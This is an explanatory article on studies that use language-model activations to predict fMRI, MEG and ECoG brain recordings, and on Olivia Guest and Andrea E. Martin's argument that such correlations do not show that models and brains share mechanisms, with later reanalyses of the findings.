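# Olivia Guest and Andrea E. Martin's critique and the studies in which language models predict brain activity

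## How does a language model predict brain activity, and what did the main studies find?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or a hidden word. Since about 2020, several laboratories have reported that the numbers a model computes for a sentence predict part of a person's brain activity when the person reads or hears the same sentence. Some of these researchers concluded that brains and language models work in partly similar ways. In 2023 the cognitive scientists Olivia Guest and Andrea E. Martin argued that such a match does not by itself show that a model does what the brain does, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret it.

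Most of the findings discussed here come from three studies. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, compared 43 language models with recordings from earlier experiments. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, trained their own models and tested them on recordings from about a hundred Dutch readers. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine patients who listened to a podcast. All three studies used an encoding model, which is a statistical mapping, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict recorded brain responses from features of the stimulus. In these studies, the features are a language model's activations, the numbers its internal units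 take on as it processes the text.

### How an encoding study works

In these studies, people read or listen to text while researchers record their brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of neurons. It divides the brain into voxels, blocks a few millimetres across, but it typically takes one image about every two seconds, and the blood responds several seconds after the word. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure the brain's magnetic fields. It tracks activity by the millisecond but locates it only coarsely. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses electrodes on the surface of the brain and measures activity precisely in both time and location. Only patients who need the implants for medical reasons, usually epilepsy, can take part, so samples are small and doctors choose where the electrodes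 go.

The researchers then give the language model the same text. The network turns each word into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes it based on the other words. The resulting list is called a contextual embedding, and "shot" gets a different one in a sentence about cameras than in one about whisky. Older methods such as GloVe produce static embeddings, which give each word the same list in every context. Researchers usually save the activations of every layer and treat each layer as a separate candidate for predicting brain activity. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, an ECoG study that used the 48-layer model GPT2-XL, fitted a separate linear model for every combination of electrode, time lag and layer.

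Researchers also have to align the text with the brain recordings in time. In their fMRI regressions, Caucheteux and King used five copies of the activations, delayed by 2 to 10 seconds, because the blood response that fMRI measures is slow. For one set of recordings, Schrimpf and colleagues paired each scan with the word closest to four seconds before it, as Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, their reanalysis of the same data.

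Next comes the regression. For a single voxel, sensor or electrode it has the form

predicted response = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

where x₁ to xₚ are the activations for one word or sentence, and b and the weights w are numbers that the regression estimates from the recordings. GPT2-XL has 1,600 activations per layer, while the larger of the two reading experiments in Schrimpf and colleagues' main dataset had 384 sentences. With more weights than sentences, a regression can reproduce its training data exactly, noise included. Ridge regression, which Caucheteux and King used, guards against this. It minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, and so keeps the weights small. The researchers pick λ by trying out values within the training data. Goldstein and colleagues took another route: they worked with 50 numbers per word and fitted ordinary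 least squares, with no penalty.

The language model receives no brain data, and its parameters stay frozen. Only the regression is fitted to the brain data, separately for each person and each recording site, so two neighbouring voxels may give quite different weights to the same 1,600 numbers. Caucheteux and King accordingly define the "representation" that their method detects as linearly readable information, meaning information that a weighted sum can recover.

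Finally, researchers test the predictions on held-out data, which are recordings they didn't use for fitting. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted on 80% of the stimuli and predicted the responses to the other 20%. They did this five times, leaving out a different fifth each time. Researchers usually measure success by the Pearson correlation, r, between predicted and recorded responses. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation.

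### Brain scores and noise ceilings

Someone who reads the same sentence twice does not produce the same recording twice. Part of the signal comes from the scanner, from the body, or from thoughts that have nothing to do with the text, and no model of the text could predict it. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how noisy the recordings are. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, define it as the correlation between a recording and its own noise-free part. For a long single recording this comes to

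ceiling = √(signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)).

Nobody can observe the noise-free part of a brain response, so researchers must estimate the ceiling from repeated presentations of the same stimulus or from other people's responses. Schrimpf and colleagues predicted one participant's responses from those of the other participants, repeated this with pools of different sizes, and extrapolated to an infinitely large pool. The brain score is the correlation between the model's predictions and held-out brain responses, often divided by the ceiling.

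Suppose a model's predictions for a voxel correlate with the held-out recordings at r = 0.30, and the ceiling is 0.32 (both numbers are invented). The brain score is 0.30 / 0.32 = 0.94, which looks nearly perfect. But the share of variance that a linear prediction accounts for is the square of the correlation, so the model accounts for 0.30² = 0.09, or 9%, of the variance in the recordings. The ceiling squared is about 0.10, so about 10% of the variance could be predicted, and the other 90% is treated as noise.

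Schrimpf and colleagues use this measure when they write that the best models predict "nearly 100% of explainable variance". "Explainable" excludes most of the recording. "Variance" is imprecise, because their methods section defines the score as a correlation divided by a ceiling that is itself a correlation. In the invented example, the ratio of variances would be 0.09 / 0.10, or 88% before rounding, rather than 94%. The difference is small near the top of the scale and disappears at 100%, but a score of 0.50 corresponds to 25% of the explainable variance.

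The same loose usage appears in *TRIBE (2025)*, which describes a model that predicts fMRI responses to films. It equates a normalised correlation of 0.54 with 54% of explainable variance, but the correlation should be squared, which gives 29%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain (2025)* squares the ceiling when it reports fractions of variance, which is the consistent method. Feghhi and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring models on R², the proportional reduction in squared error on held-out data compared with predicting the training average.

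The ceiling is also an estimate, and if it is too low, every score divided by it is inflated. Maier and colleagues, with Schrimpf as one of the senior authors, found that the 2021 extrapolation method tends to underestimate the ceiling. The method assumes that predictions level off quickly as the pool grows, and it does not account for the errors a regression makes when it has many predictors and few time points. They suggest this may be why published scores so often exceed the ceiling. Their evidence comes from mathematical analysis, simulations and fMRI recordings of 16 people watching a television episode, so the size of the error for language data is still unknown. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, they recommend reporting a range from the raw correlation to the normalised one, which would be 0.30 to 0.94 for the invented voxel.

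### Forty-three models and three sets of recordings

Schrimpf and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzed three existing sets of brain data. The main one, Pereira2018, contains fMRI data from ten people who read short passages one sentence at a time, with each sentence shown for four seconds. Nine saw 384 sentences in one experiment, and six saw 243 in another. The second, Fedorenko2016, contains ECoG data from five patients who read 52 eight-word sentences word by word. The third, Blank2014, contains fMRI data from five people who listened to stories of about five minutes each. The researchers analyzed only sites that respond more strongly to sentences than to strings of nonwords, a comparison that is a standard way to find the brain's language network.

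The 43 models ranged from static embeddings such as GloVe, through recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. For each model, the researchers report the best-scoring layer. GPT2-XL, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word, did best overall. The table gives its scores and what they imply for the raw recordings. The last two columns come from simple arithmetic on the published figures. They are only approximate, because the researchers took medians over sites and participants before dividing.

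| Dataset | Noise ceiling (r) | GPT2-XL's score | Implied raw correlation | Implied share of raw variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 (fMRI, passages) | 0.32 | close to 100% | about 0.32 | about 10% |
| Fedorenko2016 (ECoG, sentences) | 0.17 | close to 100% | about 0.17 | about 3% |
| Blank2014 (fMRI, stories) | 0.20 | 32% | about 0.06 | under 1% |

The main result holds for isolated sentences and short passages, but not for the stories. Schrimpf and colleagues give most weight to Pereira2018, where each participant saw every sentence three times and the recordings were most reliable. Models that scored well on one dataset tended to score well on the others. Across models, scores on Pereira2018 had a correlation of 0.50 with scores on Fedorenko2016 and 0.63 with scores on Blank2014.

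The researchers also examined what distinguishes the high-scoring models. They measured how well each model's activations predicted the next word in a set of Wikipedia articles, training only a linear readout. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44). This correlation was significant for Pereira2018 and Blank2014, and positive but not significant for Fedorenko2016. Performance on the other language tasks tested, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not predict brain scores. Models with higher brain scores also better predicted how long about 180 people took to read each word in a self-paced reading task (r = 0.65).

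The researchers were surprised to find that models also predicted brain activity before any training. They scored all 43 models with the networks' parameters still at their random starting values, fitting only the regression to the brain data. Untrained GPT2-XL averaged about 51% across the three datasets. Training raised scores by 53% on average, but models that scored higher untrained also tended to score higher after training (r = 0.74). As a control, the researchers gave each word a random list of numbers as long as GPT2-XL's. This scored below 15%, so a large number of predictors is not enough for a high score. A similarity measure that involves no fitting gave the same pattern. Feghhi and colleagues later traced the untrained model's score on Pereira2018 to sentence length and position, and objected to how the original study had split its data.

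### Thousands of networks with the same training text

Ready-made models differ in size, design, training text and training task, which makes it hard to tell what determines their scores. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King, then at Facebook AI Research in Paris, therefore trained their own models, all on the same 278 million words of Dutch Wikipedia. They used 36 transformer designs with 4 to 12 layers. Half of the designs learned to predict the next word, and half learned to predict a hidden word. The researchers saved each network at about 100 stages, from untrained to fully trained, which gave them 3,600 networks and 32,400 sets of embeddings to compare.

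Caucheteux and King used an existing dataset of 102 Dutch speakers, each recorded for an hour with fMRI and an hour with MEG. Each participant read 120 isolated sentences of 9 to 15 words, drawn from a set of 400 and shown one word at a time. After exclusions, 100 people remained for fMRI and 95 for MEG. To stop information leaking between the training and test data, Caucheteux and King kept each block of five consecutive sentences entirely in one or the other.

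They report raw correlations, which are tiny. A middle layer of a typical trained network scored 0.048 on fMRI and 0.041 on MEG, both far above chance across participants (p < 10⁻⁹). These figures average over the whole brain or all sensors, including places that hardly respond to language, and they come from single responses, with no repeats to average out the noise. They estimated the ceilings by predicting each person's responses from the average of the others', which gave 0.060 for fMRI and 0.020 for MEG. The model's MEG score was twice the ceiling, so that ceiling cannot have been a true upper bound.

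The researchers compared the language model's middle layer with its input layer, which holds static word embeddings, and with a separate network that recognises printed words from their images, to see what the language model added. The image network predicted the MEG data best around 100 milliseconds after a word appeared, in the visual cortex. The gain from word embeddings peaked around 400 milliseconds in the left temporal and frontal cortex, and the gain from context came at about one second, on both sides of the brain. Middle layers predicted brain activity better than input or output layers in all the designs.

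Untrained networks again scored above zero, at 0.019 on fMRI and 0.018 on MEG. Brain scores rose during training as the networks got better at predicting words. The correlation between prediction accuracy and brain score was 0.57 for fMRI and 0.77 for MEG, or 0.81 and 0.86 for middle layers alone. These correlations are higher than the 0.44 that Schrimpf and colleagues found, but they aren't directly comparable because Caucheteux and King included the same networks at many stages of training, from random to fully trained. When Caucheteux and King compared the effects of accuracy, amount of training, number of layers and other properties on brain scores, accuracy was the most important factor.

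The relation did not hold for the most accurate networks. Next-word networks matched the fMRI data best when they predicted 32% of words correctly, and the MEG data best at 43%. The most accurate ones reached 46%, but their brain scores were significantly lower.

### Brain activity before the word

Goldstein and colleagues, a group based largely at Princeton, New York University and Google, studied timing. Nine patients with epilepsy listened to a 30-minute story from the radio programme *This American Life*, without instructions to predict anything, while a total of 1,339 electrodes recorded their brain activity. In a separate experiment, other volunteers went through the transcript and guessed each next word, with 50 people guessing each word. They were right 28% of the time on average, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". GPT-2 generally gave higher probabilities to the words that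 people found easier to predict (r = 0.79).

To predict the recordings, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each electrode at each of 161 time lags, from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after, and tested each regression on held-out words. With static GloVe embeddings, 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere gave significant predictions. Accuracy peaked 150 to 200 milliseconds after the word began, but was above chance as early as 800 milliseconds before it. This is called pre-onset encoding, meaning that a word's embedding predicts brain activity from before the listener hears the word. Smoothing during signal processing could make later activity appear earlier, but by 93 milliseconds at most.

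A more serious complication is that neighbouring words in natural speech depend on each other. If a listener has just heard "United", the next word is likely to be "States", so an embedding of "States" carries information about "United", to which the brain is still responding. Goldstein and colleagues ran several controls for this. They removed from each GloVe embedding the information it shared with the embedding of the previous word. They also replaced GloVe with arbitrary embeddings, 50 random numbers per word, which identify a word but carry no information about its relations to other words. They then repeated the test with these arbitrary embeddings after dropping every pair of adjacent words that occurred more than once. Pre-onset encoding stayed significant each time. Adding the upcoming word's arbitrary embedding to that of the previous word also improved the prediction of pre-onset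 activity. These controls address dependence on one preceding word. When they shuffled the embeddings across the whole story, encoding fell to about zero.

They also separated the words that were among GPT-2's five most likely candidates (62%) from those that were not. For the words outside the top five, brain activity matched the embedding of GPT-2's wrong prediction before the word began and the embedding of the word actually spoken afterwards. The results were similar when they used the volunteers' predictions instead of GPT-2's.

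Contextual embeddings from GPT-2 predicted brain activity better than GloVe embeddings, both before and after the word. They significantly predicted activity at 208 left-hemisphere electrodes, including 71 where GloVe's did not. For each word, the researchers used the activations from which GPT-2 predicts that word, computed before the network receives it. When they averaged the embeddings over all occurrences of a word, which removes the local context, performance fell to GloVe's level. Performance also fell substantially when they swapped embeddings between occurrences of the same word, so that "monkey" in one sentence got the embedding for "monkey" in another.

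## What do Guest and Martin argue, and is the argument sound?

Guest and Martin ask what researchers can conclude from a good brain score about how the brain works. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, studies how scientists use models and theories. Andrea E. Martin leads a research group at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, also in Nijmegen, and is developing a theory of how populations of neurons represent sentence structure.

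Martin set out an early version of the argument in a social media thread on 14 September 2020. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022) applied it to a specific case in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*. In an earlier experiment, people had listened to four-word sentences at four words per second, and their brain activity showed rhythms at one, two and four cycles per second, the rates of the sentences, phrases and words. Frank and Yang then reproduced all three rhythms from static word embeddings, without combining the words into sentences. Some people in the field took this to mean that the brain does not represent whole sentences either. Ten Oever and colleagues object that the simulation does not prove this, and add that Frank and Yang never said it did.

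Guest and Martin made the general argument in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023). The paper is about cognitive computational neuroscience, the field that uses computer models to explain how the nervous system supports thought and behaviour. Guest and Martin translate sentences from published studies, most of them about vision, into formal logic to check whether the reasoning is valid.

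### From "correlates" to "does what humans do"

The argument uses two statements. P is "the model correlates with human data", which may be behaviour or brain recordings. Q is "the model does what humans do". Guest and Martin think that the field often appears to reason like this:

1. If P, then Q.
2. P.
3. Therefore, Q.

Logicians call this form modus ponens. It is valid, so if lines 1 and 2 are true, line 3 must be true. In one of the paper's examples, which takes its wording from a 2015 vision study, line 1 is that if neural networks correlate with fMRI data, they are "a suitable computational basis" for the brain. Line 2 is that they do correlate, and line 3 is that they are therefore such a basis. Line 2 is a measurement, so the dispute is about line 1.

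Guest and Martin question whether the field actually believes line 1. Anyone who accepts "if P then Q" must also accept that if Q is false, P is false, an inference logicians call modus tollens. Guest and Martin test this with adversarial images. Someone alters the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people don't notice, and a network that normally classifies photographs well labels it a gibbon. Here the network plainly does not do what humans do. By modus tollens, it should not correlate with human data, but researchers have already measured that it does. Instead of drawing that conclusion, researchers say that the network needs different training or extra mechanisms, or they look for something human-like in the mistake. Guest and Martin conclude that the field applies the rule to a model's successes but not to its failures.

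The example also supports a simpler objection. If a network matches people on ordinary photographs but fails on the altered panda, P is true and Q is false, and one such case refutes "if P then Q" as a general rule. A defender could narrow Q to "does what humans do with ordinary photographs", but Q would then add little to P.

Guest and Martin argue that only the reverse conditional, "if Q then P", is defensible. If a model does what people do (Q), its activity or behaviour should correlate with theirs (P). But inferring Q from this conditional and P is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. For example, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because a street cleaner may have passed.

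"If Q then P" does imply that a model that does not correlate with human data does not do what humans do. *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation* (2024), an article on encoding models of language, accepts the argument in this form. It warns against concluding that the brain predicts upcoming words merely because a next-word model's features predict brain activity, but says that a lack of predictive ability clearly shows that model and brain are not equivalent. "Clearly" is too strong for real recordings, because a low score counts against the model together with every assumption behind the test. For example, GPT2-XL's low score on Schrimpf and colleagues' story data could be due to the model, to a poor estimate of the noise ceiling, or to a regression with too little data.

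### Two clocks

P can be true while Q is false because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs, a principle called multiple realizability. Guest and Martin illustrate it with two mantelpiece clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Opening the digital clock would not show how the gears in the other work. Inferring from the matching faces that the mechanisms also match would lead to the false conclusion that the digital clock needs winding, as the clockwork one does.

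The clocks have the same functional role but different mechanisms. A system's functional role is what it does with its inputs, and its mechanism is how its parts do it. "Children perform addition" describes a functional role, which a person can fill by mental arithmetic or with a calculator. Where to draw the line depends on the level of description. A programmer may know exactly which algorithm a program follows but not what the processor does, because modern processors run some instructions before it is certain they will be needed. Guest and Martin think that researchers blur the distinction when they treat a match with brain data as a sort of Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. Passing such a test shows something about functional role, but the field's stated aim is to find mechanisms.

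An obvious objection to the clock example is that encoding studies compare activity inside a network with activity inside a brain, which seems more like opening both clocks than comparing their faces. Guest and Martin answer that brain recordings, like behaviour, are data, which can support a proposed mechanism but are not themselves a mechanism.

Extending the paper's clock example makes this more concrete. Suppose the digital clock counts seconds in binary. A weighted sum of its digits gives the elapsed time, and the total rotation of a gear in the clockwork clock is proportional to the elapsed time too. A linear regression on the chip's digits would therefore predict the gear's rotation in held-out data almost perfectly. This would correctly show that both clocks carry linearly readable information about the time, but not whether the gear works like the chip. Comparing internals this way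 does rule out some candidates, such as a painted clock face with nothing behind it, but it cannot distinguish between mechanisms that track the same quantity.

### What the argument leaves open

Guest and Martin call neural networks useful, both as demonstrations that something is possible and as proposals about mechanisms. They allow that a model might be exactly like human cognition, and object only to inferring this from the correlation, because they consider a good fit necessary but not sufficient.

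Guest and Martin demand that anyone who offers a network as a mechanism say which of its properties provides the explanation. One uninformative answer is that a deep network, like the brain, turns inputs into outputs by a nonlinear transformation. That describes everything the brain does, so it explains nothing in particular about language or vision.

In June 2023 Martin went further, stating publicly that language models are not in any way a model of the mind. The logical argument does not establish this. If P does not prove Q, Q may still be true, and denying it requires separate evidence. Martin gave some other reasons for the denial on the podcast Brain Inspired, in an episode released on 28 June 2023. One is that statistics shape language but do not define it, because people say things they have never heard, which in Martin's view takes something like rules with variables. Another is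 that human thoughts are about things, a property that Martin thinks no artificial system has. A reader can accept everything in the 2023 paper and still reject either of these claims.

Martin was also more guarded in the same interview, saying that there are endless ways to produce a given behaviour, so a language model's success need not reveal anything about how the brain does it. Martin added that other researchers might reasonably study the models to learn what text alone can teach. Martin compared language models to the old geocentric models of astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. Those models could predict the positions of planets better than heliocentric ones because astronomers kept adding parameters that "essentially overfit the data".

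The comparison with geocentric astronomy supports the main point, that a model can predict well and have the wrong mechanism. "Overfit" is a less apt word, because an overfitted model does badly on new data. Geocentric astronomers predicted future positions tolerably well, and encoding studies also test their predictions on held-out recordings. The history also suggests that evidence helps when competing theories disagree about it. In 1610 Galileo saw Venus pass through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's geocentric system could not produce.

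### The objection that science is inductive

Scientists usually argue from evidence that makes a hypothesis more or less probable. Nearly all of these arguments are deductively invalid, but scientists seldom claim otherwise. If Guest and Martin objected only that brain scores do not prove anything with certainty, their objection would apply equally to geology and medicine.

Guest and Martin anticipate this objection, saying that they are reconstructing arguments they find in the literature, not recommending deductive rules for inductive problems. They even suggest that nobody explicitly believes "if P then Q" about something as complex as the brain, which makes it harder to say who commits the fallacy. They support their case with quotations but do not count how often the fallacy occurs across the field, and several of the quotations use "may" or "suggests". They grant that such wording makes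 the argument probabilistic, but warn that readers can still draw the fallacious inference.

They also grant that abduction, or inference to the best available explanation, has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. A doctor who sees a rash and infers measles, for example, reasons from "if measles, then rash". Good abduction differs from the fallacy in that the reasoner compares the explanation with others. Guest and Martin doubt that the field yet has several good explanations to compare. They discuss probability briefly, and hold that probabilistic inference is subject to the same constraints as deduction because its premises must also be true of the world.

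A calculation shows how much of this is right. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not Guest and Martin's own. Let P now stand for a good brain score, and suppose that a researcher starts by giving Q a probability of 0.20. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Q after seeing the good score is

0.20 × a / (0.20 × a + 0.80 × b),

where a is the chance of such a score if Q is true, and b is the chance of it if some rival explanation is true instead. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, this gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or 0.22. The score has hardly changed anything. Now suppose that the researcher adds controls, and the score stays high in a way that rival explanations would allow only one time in ten. With b = 0.1 and a unchanged, the result is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 0.69.

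| Starting probability of Q | Chance of the score if Q is true (a) | Chance of the score under rivals (b) | Probability of Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

Even if Q guaranteed a good score, as in the table's second row, the probability would rise only to 0.24 if rival explanations predicted the same score. Ten independent replications, each as weak as the result in the top row, would together raise it to about 0.45, but they would not be independent if one overlooked factor could produce all ten results. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* that overlooked confounds can produce an apparent match. The bottom row has the same controls but a more sceptical starting point, and two people who began with 0.20 and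 0.05 would still disagree afterwards.

So the inductive objection succeeds against the strongest reading of the argument. A correlation can be evidence for Q, sometimes good evidence, even though the inference is deductively invalid. But the calculation supports much of what Guest and Martin say. How strongly a brain score supports Q depends on b, which cannot be worked out from the score alone. To estimate b, researchers have to list the rival explanations and work out what each predicts.

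How low b can go depends on what Q means. If Q is a claim about functional role, such as that the model and the brain both track which words are likely to come next, researchers can test the main rival explanations one at a time, as Goldstein and colleagues did when they controlled for the preceding word. If Q is a claim about mechanism, any other mechanism that carries the same information is a rival that predicts the same good score. Controls for sentence length or neighbouring words don't rule out such a rival, so b stays high. To lower b, researchers would need an experiment in which two mechanisms with the same functional role lead to different recordings. The argument is therefore strong against claims about mechanism but considerably weaker against modest claims about shared information.

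### Recommendations and later work

Guest and Martin say they oppose prescribing remedies, but they propose three steps. First, researchers should write out their reasoning formally, check that it is consistent, and keep track of the direction of their causal claims. Second, they should say whether they are making a claim about functional role or about mechanism, with multiple realizability in mind. Third, they should present their inferences as abduction, within an explicit account of how their work moves from theory to model to data and back. For researchers who don't want a fully formal treatment, they offer plain questions, such as how the model connects theory with data and what it contributes to psychology. An encoding study could adopt all of this without changing its regressions, although the abductive step would require the researchers to name competing explanations.

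Guest and Martin extended their 2023 argument in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), published in *Psychological Review*. The paper widens the target from a single inference to all of connectionism, the tradition in cognitive science that explains thought through networks of simple, connected units. They distinguish a classical and a modern tendency within that tradition, with different goals, mechanisms and scientific questions, and treat neural networks both as scientific instruments and as an influence on what the field finds worth thinking about. They also generalize their earlier complaint about successes and failures, saying that researchers often fail to follow important lines of argument to their end. They hope that closer attention to theory could spare the field its cycle of enthusiasm for AI and disappointment with it. Guest (2026) presented the same analysis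 in *The metatheoretical calculus of connectionism*, a seminar at the University of Sussex.

In a 2026 commentary, *On Models, Prediction, and Scientific Roles Thereof*, Guest and colleagues argue that computational models of cognition should not have to provide numerical predictions, and that scientists should not confuse such models with statistical models of data. This is in some tension with the 2023 paper, which treats a good fit as necessary. If a cognitive model does not have to provide numerical predictions, a poor brain score is weaker evidence against it than "if Q then P" implies.

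## Does the argument apply to the three language studies?

Guest and Martin cite only one of the three studies, the one by Goldstein and colleagues, in its 2021 preprint version. They quote its phrase "biologically feasible computational framework" as wording that readers could stretch into a claim about mechanism. They also credit Goldstein and colleagues with acknowledging that neural networks may rely on memorization and interpolation. Applying the argument to the other two studies, by Schrimpf and colleagues and by Caucheteux and King, therefore extends the 2023 paper.

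The published version of the Goldstein study still has the phrase about biological feasibility in its abstract. But in the discussion, Goldstein and colleagues write that transformers "are not biologically feasible", because transformers process in parallel what the brain processes largely word by word. They add that brains and models can share computational principles without implementing them in similar ways. So they mostly agree with Guest and Martin about mechanism, and the abstract is loosely worded. The study's main claims are about functional role, so the question is whether rival explanations would predict the same recordings.

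### Good predictors and the predicting brain

Schrimpf and colleagues conclude that predictive processing, in which the brain supposedly predicts its upcoming input continually, "fundamentally shapes" language comprehension. They found that models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores. Their conclusion also depends on the premise that these models match the brain because the brain predicts words too.

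Antonello and Huth (2024) dispute that premise in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*. They argue, much as Guest and Martin do, that the inference in the 2021 study is backwards, because although a model that shares a feature with the brain should fit it better, the best-fitting model may have features that the brain lacks.

Antonello and Huth also tested a rival explanation, using fMRI recordings of five people who listened to about five hours of podcast stories. A separate story, played five times, served as the test. They extracted 97 sets of features from word embeddings, language models, translation models and programs that label parts of speech or names. The better a feature set predicted the next word, the better it predicted brain responses, with a correlation of 0.847. Because the test story was separate, this correlation can't come from neighbouring sentences being split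 between the training and test data.

The rival explanation is that some features are useful for language tasks in general, including next-word prediction. To measure general usefulness, Antonello and Huth trained a small linear network for each feature set. The network had to compress the relevant information from ordinary word embeddings into 20 numbers, and they scored how well those numbers predicted the other 96 feature sets. This score had a correlation of 0.864 with how well the feature sets predicted brain activity, which is not significantly different from 0.847. They then scored each feature set only on how well it predicted the features inside an English-to-German translation model. That correlation was 0.780, although none of the participants spoke fluent German, so a high correlation does not show that the brain performs the task.

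Antonello and Huth acknowledge that the result doesn't show that general usefulness is the cause. The measures are so closely related that a correlation with any one of them cannot identify the cause. Schrimpf and colleagues had ruled out some alternatives by finding that performance on other language tasks did not predict brain scores. But those tasks measured particular skills, such as judging grammar, and a model with broadly useful features can still be mediocre at each of them.

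A second test compared layers within one model. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and its ability to predict the next word rises almost steadily from the first to the last. Its match with the brain peaks 60 to 80% of the way through the layers and then drops sharply. Antonello and Huth fitted encoding models using the ninth layer, the twelfth, and both together, and found that adding the twelfth to the ninth explained no significant additional variance. If some brain area represented the next word much as the twelfth layer does, adding that layer should have explained more of the variance there.

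This test is less decisive than the first because the brain might predict meanings instead of particular words, or its predictions might be too brief for fMRI to detect. Antonello and Huth acknowledge both possibilities. They count their results as evidence against the claim that encoding studies support predictive processing, but not against predictive processing itself.

### What GPT2-XL was matching

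The brain scores are also open to question. For their main dataset, Schrimpf and colleagues divided sentences at random between training and test data, so sentences from the same short passage could end up in both. fMRI signals drift slowly, which makes neighbouring recordings similar regardless of the text. To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues, who include Idan Blank, an author of the original study, built a control model that represents each sentence with numbers that don't depend on its words. These numbers are similar for neighbouring sentences within a passage and unrelated across passages.

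With the random division, this control model predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL did. It accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the larger experiment and 62.7% in the smaller one. The choice of division also reversed the ranking of layers, with early and late layers doing best under the random division and middle layers doing best when whole passages stayed together. The reported score of nearly 100% is therefore weak evidence about language.

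Feghhi and colleagues then kept passages together and asked how much of GPT2-XL's remaining success simpler features could explain. They added the features in order of complexity:

| Features, added cumulatively | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, 384 sentences | Share, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
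| Embeddings that separate a word's senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

The trained GPT2-XL explained only 3 to 4% of the raw variance here. Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of the variance that the untrained version explained in one experiment, and all of it in the other. This weakens the suggestion in the 2021 abstract that a model's architecture contributes substantially to its match with brain activity.

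The rows of the table support different conclusions. Sentence length and position are nuisance variables, and a match that depends on them has little to do with comprehension. Word embeddings carry information about what words mean, so a match based on them concerns language, but it doesn't require the model to combine words in context or the brain to predict anything.

The results were weaker in the other two datasets. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence predicted brain activity 90.8% as well as GPT2-XL did, and accounted for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explained. For the recorded stories, Feghhi and colleagues kept each story entirely in either the training or the test data. GPT2-XL then predicted none of the 60 brain regions significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. They caution that these datasets are small, and that complex features may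 add much more when researchers have many hours of recordings from each person.

There is also evidence on the other side. In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) compared 19 text-trained transformers with recordings from the smaller of the two passage experiments. As a control, Parra used three transformers with a similar architecture and training task that had learned to fill in gaps in protein data. These did not match the brain recordings. Exposure to language therefore matters, and being a large network trained to fill gaps is not enough. But the protein models also lack knowledge of word meanings, so the result fits the word-embedding explanation as well as it fits predictive processing. If Parra's training and test sets shared passages, as in the 2021 study, slow drift could also have raised the scores.

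Better prediction doesn't always bring a better match to brain data, which is a further problem for the 2021 conclusion. In *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, Lin and Schuler (2025) used surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability. Across 17 models, the larger ones, which predict text better, fitted the brain data worse. This held for 78 people listening to stories and for the passage recordings, although the second trend was no longer significant when they averaged over participants. The likely reason is that large models anticipate rare words that surprise people. The finding doesn't contradict earlier reports that the activations of larger models fit better, because surprisal is only one number per word. But if the brain predicts words, it evidently doesn't predict them as a large model does. Parra cites work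 in which alignment grows with model size only up to about human-level linguistic competence.

### How much does "partially" concede?

Caucheteux and King's strongest conclusion, stated in their title, is that brains and algorithms "partially converge". They found that networks predicted brain responses better as the networks learned to predict words, up to a point. "Converge" suggests that the two systems have arrived at similar solutions. Drawing that conclusion from the scores requires assuming that the linearly readable information they share reflects a similar way of processing language, and isn't just information that any competent system would need.

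The word "partially" qualifies the claim to allow for the small size of the match and for the lower brain scores of the networks that predicted words most accurately. If predicting words were all that language models and the brain had in common, those networks should have matched the brain best.

Caucheteux and King's comparison is also stronger than one across ready-made models because they trained all their networks on the same text. But they could not separate accuracy from general usefulness, because a network that learns to predict words also learns about grammar, topic and meaning. The alternative that Antonello and Huth propose therefore applies here too. Antonello and Huth's layer test builds on Caucheteux and King's finding that middle layers match the brain best.

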